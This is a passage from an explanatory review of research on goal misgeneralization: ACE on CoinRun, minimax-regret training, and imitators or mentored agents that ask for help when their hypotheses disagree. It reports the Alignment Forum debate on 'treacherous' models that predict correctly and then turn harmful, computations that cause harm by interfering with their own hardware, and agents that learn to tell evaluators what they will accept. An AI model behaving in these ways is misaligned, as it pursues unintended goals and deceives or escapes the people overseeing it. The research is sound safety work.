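3. Use ACE to compare the two sets of records and produce two candidate reward functions, $R_0$ and $R_1$.
4. Either train the agent to maximize the average of the two, or show a person one high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which is right.
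5. If the person chooses $R_1$, train for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using $R_1$ as the reward.

$R_0$ turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end, and $R_1$ to reaching the coin. In idealized form, they give these rewards:

| Situation | $R_0$ | $R_1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin reached at the right-hand end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin reached elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
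| Right-hand end reached, no coin there | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The candidates differ exactly where the intended goal is unclear. Their difference could therefore be a better reason to ask for help than a single agent's action probabilities, which had mostly led to requests at the wall. Armstrong and colleagues did not test using this difference to decide when to ask for help, but they did have a person choose between two images, which is a simple request for help.

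They tested each agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins:

| Agent | Reached the coin | Gain over the simple policy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple policy that moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% | 16.20 |

In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin beside them. These examples suggest that ACE changed the agent's goal and did not just help it avoid obstacles.

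Maximizing the average gives a cautious agent a reason to visit both the coin and the end of the level. But if collecting the coin ends the level, as in the ordinary game, an agent that takes the coin first loses its chance to earn the other half of the reward. It would do better to run to the end and then come back for the coin, which is harder. This may be one reason the cautious agent reached fewer coins than the agent trained on $R_1$ alone.

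### Did ACE solve the problem?

In Armstrong and colleagues' *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, the final agent still missed the coin on 28% of levels, compared with 41% for the standard agent, so ACE removed a little under a third of the failures. Some of the remaining levels may be too hard for the agent. Testing an agent trained with the true reward on moved coins would show how much room for improvement was left, but the paper includes no such agent.

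The agents were tested on 50,000 levels, so chance in the choice of levels can't explain the differences. But the paper gives only one success rate per agent, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The ACE agent also had extra practice on levels with moved coins. Giving the standard agent the same practice with $R_0$ as its reward would separate the benefit of a better goal from the benefit of more training.

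The agent needs no reward from the new levels, but the method has other requirements:

- **Examples of the new situation.** The 50 unlabelled levels have to include some where the coin is away from the wall. Levels of the old kind would not help.
- **The right candidate.** If neither reward function were about the coin, a person could only choose between two wrong goals.
- **Someone who knows the intended goal.** A person can easily recognize a coin in an image, but a goal such as "treat the patient well" may be hard to judge from one picture.
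- **Room to practise.** The agent explores the new levels before anyone has settled its goal, which is harmless in a game but could be dangerous for a car.

In a *Fortune* article about Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, Kahn (2023) reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many examples. The company wanted the agent to find the right goal the first time it met unfamiliar data. That would remove the need to collect examples in advance, but the agent would still need information about which goal is intended. The 50 levels contain no rewards, so they can show that two goals no longer coincide but not which one the designer wanted.

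CoinRun is the only environment in the paper. Armstrong and colleagues call success there a good start and expect ACE to work on many similar problems. Kahn mentions that ACE had also done well on a test for detecting toxic language, but that is a classification task. DivDis independently supports the general idea in classifiers, and Benoit and colleagues warn about when it fails. For agents, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the title does. In one game, with examples of the change and one answer from a person, learning two reward functions substantially reduced the failures.

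### Searching for levels where the proxy fails

Another approach is to teach the agent the right goal before it encounters the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues assume that no reward is available on levels where the candidate goals call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead assumes that the designers can train on such levels with a reliable reward, but that the levels are rare and nobody has identified them.

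The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is how far its expected return $V$ falls below the best possible:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, reaching it gives a reward of 1, and a mouse always goes to the corner. The mouse's average regret is 0.01, so ordinary training gives only a weak signal to change its behaviour. But its regret is 1 in the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary to pick the mazes with the highest regret, and the mouse then trains on those.

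Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove one theorem about each kind of training. Returns are scaled from 0 to 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels where a policy that is perfect for the proxy can lose more than $C$ of the intended return, and let $\beta$ be the share of such levels after deployment.

If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, ordinary training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the highest average return can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best intended return (**Theorem 1**). In the maze example, this can happen if training stops within 0.01 of the optimum.

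**Theorem 2** concerns a policy whose worst-case expected regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. After deployment, its expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The argument has three steps:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally on every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. The trained policy's expected regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ for any mixture of levels the adversary could choose.
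3. The levels after deployment are one such mixture.

The last step fails if deployment includes levels that the adversary could not choose. The theorem also describes an ideal result of training, which real algorithms may not reach.

The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds, where they varied the share of training levels that distinguished the goals between 0.001% and 10%. When the proxy was a corner, as in the maze example, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy unless the share was around 10%. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at smaller shares. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, training on random levels worked once the share reached about 1%.

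The most successful method, ACCEL, keeps a collection of high-regret levels and makes small changes to them. With exact regret values, it worked in all three worlds at every share above zero. These values came from a program that solved each level, which would rarely be possible in a realistic task. A more practical estimate compares the agent's latest return on a level with its highest return there.

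This estimate failed in the third world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. In training there were usually plenty of chests and few keys, so collecting every key was a good proxy. On levels with many keys and few chests, the mouse rarely got a high return by chance, so the estimate had no good result to compare with and left out much of the regret. ACCEL then did worse than training on random levels.

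If none of the original training levels separates the goals, the adversary has to create levels that do. ACCEL could do this when its changes could move the cheese out of the corner.

Minimax regret therefore suits designers who can simulate a wide range of situations and reward the agent correctly in all of them, even if they don't know which ones matter. ACE suits designers who can observe the new situations but cannot provide rewards in them. If the goals first require different behavior after deployment, neither method can prepare the agent, so it has to recognize the ambiguity and ask before it acts.

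## Guarantees for agents that ask when hypotheses disagree

An agent can recognize that its goal is ambiguous only if it considers more than one explanation of what it has learned. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an agent that does this and asks for help when the explanations disagree. They proved limits on how often it asks and on how likely it is to cause events that its teacher would probably have avoided. Their theory covers agents that cannot reset after a mistake.

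### An imitator that uses the lowest probability

The agent imitates a demonstrator, such as a human expert. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. A model gives a probability for every action after any history of events. At each time step, the imitator works as follows:

1. **Update the weights.** Use Bayes' rule to favour the models that best predicted the demonstrator's past actions. The imitator's own actions don't count.
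2. **Keep the top models.** Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it.
3. **Take the minimum.** Give each action the lowest probability that any top model gives it.
4. **Ask with the rest.** These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, let the demonstrator choose.

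Suppose two top models give left and right the probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.3. If both models gave (0.5, 0.5), it would never ask, because both would predict that the demonstrator chooses at random. The rule therefore responds to epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. Once both models are in the top set, their weights make no difference.

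If the first model is the true one, the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time when asked. The overall probability of left is then 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.61, and that of right is 0.39, up from 0.3 with the demonstrator in charge. As long as the true model is in the top set, no action can be twice as likely on any one step as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, and an action that the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

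### Bounds on queries and unlikely events

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, $w$ the prior weight of the true model and $|A|$ the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Since the sum of the cubes of $\theta_t$, the probability of asking at step $t$, is finite, $\theta_t$ must approach zero, but the total number of queries can still grow without limit. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

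They also prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes this more likely, but dividing $\alpha$ by 10 multiplies the bound on queries by 1,000.

The last result concerns events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, such as a disaster. It assumes that the consequences of an action don't depend on who chose it. If the event would have probability $p$ over $t$ steps with the demonstrator acting, the probability that it happens with the imitator acting, and the true model always in the top set, is at most roughly

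$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p}\right)^3}$$

This leaves out a small correction to the logarithm. The bound approaches zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, $w = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $10^{-7{,}300{,}000}$. In practice, the theorem is informative only about events that the demonstrator would essentially never cause.

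The imitator did far better than the bounds guarantee in a toy example, where it chose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. It had about half a million models to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times, and no client quit. If the models started with equal weights, $s$ would be about $2 \times 10^{50}$. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better proof could tighten the bounds.

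### Asking about unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Without a mentor, the agent could only find out whether an untried action leads to a very good outcome or a disaster by trying it.

The payoff $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs. A payoff of 0.999 at every step gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a low average risk per step is not enough.

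The main assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for some constant $L$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If $L$ is 0.1 and the agent uses advice from a situation 0.05 away, the extra risk is at most 0.005.

This assumption alone does not make the agent safe. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many short sections. The correct action in each section is independent of the others, so advice about one section doesn't help in the rest. If the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps, it has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds little risk, but the agent makes so many wrong guesses that catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor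 would always avoid it.

Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm uses Hedge, a standard learning method that gives more weight to policies that have better matched the mentor's answers, which limits the number of mistakes. Before taking the action Hedge selects, the agent checks whether the mentor chose that action in a situation within a set distance of the current one. If not, it asks the mentor, which limits how bad each mistake can be. As the number of steps grows, the agent's overall risk approaches the mentor's or falls below it, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

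### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn reward in an MDP where some actions are irreversible. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, with each following its own path from the same start. An agent that gets trapped in a bad state therefore keeps accumulating regret, even if it does as well as possible from then on.

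The proof divides this regret into how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's would be in the same states, and how much worse the agent's states are than those the mentor would have reached. Local generalization limits how far one imperfect action can shift the probabilities of later states, so the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also keeps the agent close to the mentor's path.

For $T$ steps and situations described by $n$ numbers, the bounds on regret and queries both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. This is slower than $T$, so regret per step and the query rate both approach zero. With many dimensions, however, they do so very slowly. Here are the query rates that the formula gives if every other factor is 1:

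| Dimensions | Query rate over 1 million steps | Steps needed for a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations with queries, so they expect that data collected in advance could significantly improve the bounds.

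### Four premises

The case for detecting a harmful action through disagreement has four premises:

1. The truth is among the agent's hypotheses.
2. It keeps enough weight to affect what the agent does.
3. The hypotheses differ before the agent takes the harmful action.
4. Someone can give the right answer in time.

In Cohen and colleagues' design, the truth is the correct model of the demonstrator. If the top set contains this model, the imitator cannot choose an action that the demonstrator would never take, so for such actions the first two premises imply the third. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the correct policy is in a known class, but their agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, whether or not its hypotheses disagree.

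Michael Cohen presented the imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained for. The worry here is a "treacherous" model, which predicts the demonstrator correctly until a critical moment and then predicts something harmful. The post started a long debate among alignment researchers.

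### Is the truth among the hypotheses?

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough but do not prove it.

Evan Hubinger objected that neural network training, unlike the Bayesian imitator, finds one network that performs well and doesn't keep a weighted list of alternatives. Training several networks may not help much, because networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. Vlad Mikulik also worried that all the top models might make the same errors. Cohen agreed that this could happen in an ensemble of neural networks and said the solution applied only to idealized Bayesian reasoning.

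Vanessa Kosoy defended the result, arguing that the inner alignment problem exists even for a perfect Bayesian, so solving it there is progress. Kosoy suggested applying the idea to deep learning by training a population of networks and checking how well they agree, but accepted that this would have no formal guarantee. Hubinger had first said that Cohen assumed the problem away, but withdrew this after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represented the training process.

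Plaut and colleagues' agent also needs a reliable measure of similarity. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure must rate them as very different. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant example, not a description of how the measure works. Plaut and colleagues compare access to this distance to having a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has. In CoinRun, a measure that ignored the coin's position would rate a level with a moved coin as familiar.

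### Does the truth keep enough weight?

Koen Holtman gave an example with 10 billion equally likely models, only one of which is correct. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the imitator keeps 10,000 of them, probably not including the correct one. If the correct model is dropped and all the incorrect models turn treacherous at the same moment, the imitator will take the harmful action without asking. With $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, it keeps every model and asks. But lowering $\alpha$ this far multiplies the bound on queries by $10^{21}$, and choosing $\alpha$ well requires an estimate of the correct model's prior weight.

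Paul Christiano argued that keeping the true model could require too many queries. The full discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* gives an example with $N$ models and $N$ decisions. At one critical decision, every model except the true one predicts the same catastrophic action. At each other decision, all but one false model predict the correct action. The agent always finds one model disagreeing with the rest and must ask every time because it can't tell whether that model is the true one. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to $1/w$, and Christiano thought $w$ was probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a realistic model of a person.

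Cohen replied that ordinary observations would quickly rule out most false models. After that, the number of queries would depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' total weight to the true model's. Christiano thought this ratio could still be enormous. In a prior that favours short programs, each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a treacherous model 100 bits shorter than the true one would have $2^{100}$ times its weight. Cohen expected treacherous models to be longer, because they must both predict the demonstrator and determine when to deviate. Christiano answered that the shortest program might work out a model of the demonstrator for itself, and that such a program could be treacherous.

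Kosoy sketched an algorithm with a better bound for a demonstrator who never acts at random. If treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$ and the true model has at least $\delta$, the number of queries is about

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this is about 10,000 queries. Christiano accepted the argument but thought $\varepsilon/\delta$ could be $2^{100}$ or more, so they still disagreed about whether the approach is practical.

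In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) later responded to six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and colleagues. They concluded that all six are flawed.

### Do the hypotheses differ in time?

Hubinger suggested that treacherous models could all predict correctly until the true model dropped out of the top set, then turn harmful together. Cohen replied that this can't happen if $\alpha$ is low enough, because the true model will keep enough weight to stay in the set.

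Kosoy raised a different problem, that a computation could cause harm through its physical side effects, such as interfering with the hardware that runs it, rather than through the action it recommends. The models might then agree on every action, and comparing their predictions would reveal nothing. Cohen agreed that the proposal doesn't cover such attacks.

Disagreement can also come too late for help to be useful. An expert driver might take an icy road because they know how to handle a skid. An imitator could be confident that the expert would take the road but unsure how the expert would handle a skid, and once the car is skidding there may be no time to ask.

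### Is help available?

Kosoy's algorithm assumes that asking is always safe, which Kosoy said should be questioned. Christiano pointed out that many systems might stop and wait for help at the same time. Cohen had argued that models get removed when they make mistakes, but Holtman noted that this is no protection if the mistake kills the demonstrator, who could then no longer answer queries.

Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. They acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available and want to study agents that learn caution from bad but survivable experiences.

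### Two goals that training cannot separate

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a lemma that might seem to rule out any solution. They call training ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. Suppose training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a wrong one, and in some new situation every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does very badly on the intended one. Then a training method that could produce any agent that performs optimally in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The method has no basis for rejecting this agent, because the agent performs perfectly in training.

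The lemma concerns which agent results when training produces only one. An ensemble that contains both goals can still detect that they conflict, because the lemma assumes that they require different behaviour in some new situation. Detecting this difference doesn't require identifying which goal is right.

Suppose an imitator has two models of a demonstrator in Maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner", with equal weights. The cheese was always in the corner during training, so the weights never changed. At a junction in a new maze, the cheese is to the left and the corner is to the right. Each model gives one direction probability 1 and the other probability 0, so the minimum across the models is 0 for both directions and the imitator is certain to ask. If the demonstrator goes left, Bayes' rule eliminates the corner model, which the training data could not do.

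The ensemble must contain both goals. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true model is among the candidates from the start, but nothing guarantees that an ensemble of trained networks will include it.

The person the agent asks also has to know what is right. Friedl and colleagues study AI systems that answer questions about facts their human evaluators can't observe directly. They prove that, under their assumptions, if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every optimal agent learns to give the answers the evaluator would accept, even when the agent has better information. An agent that asks such an evaluator for help could become more confident in a wrong answer.
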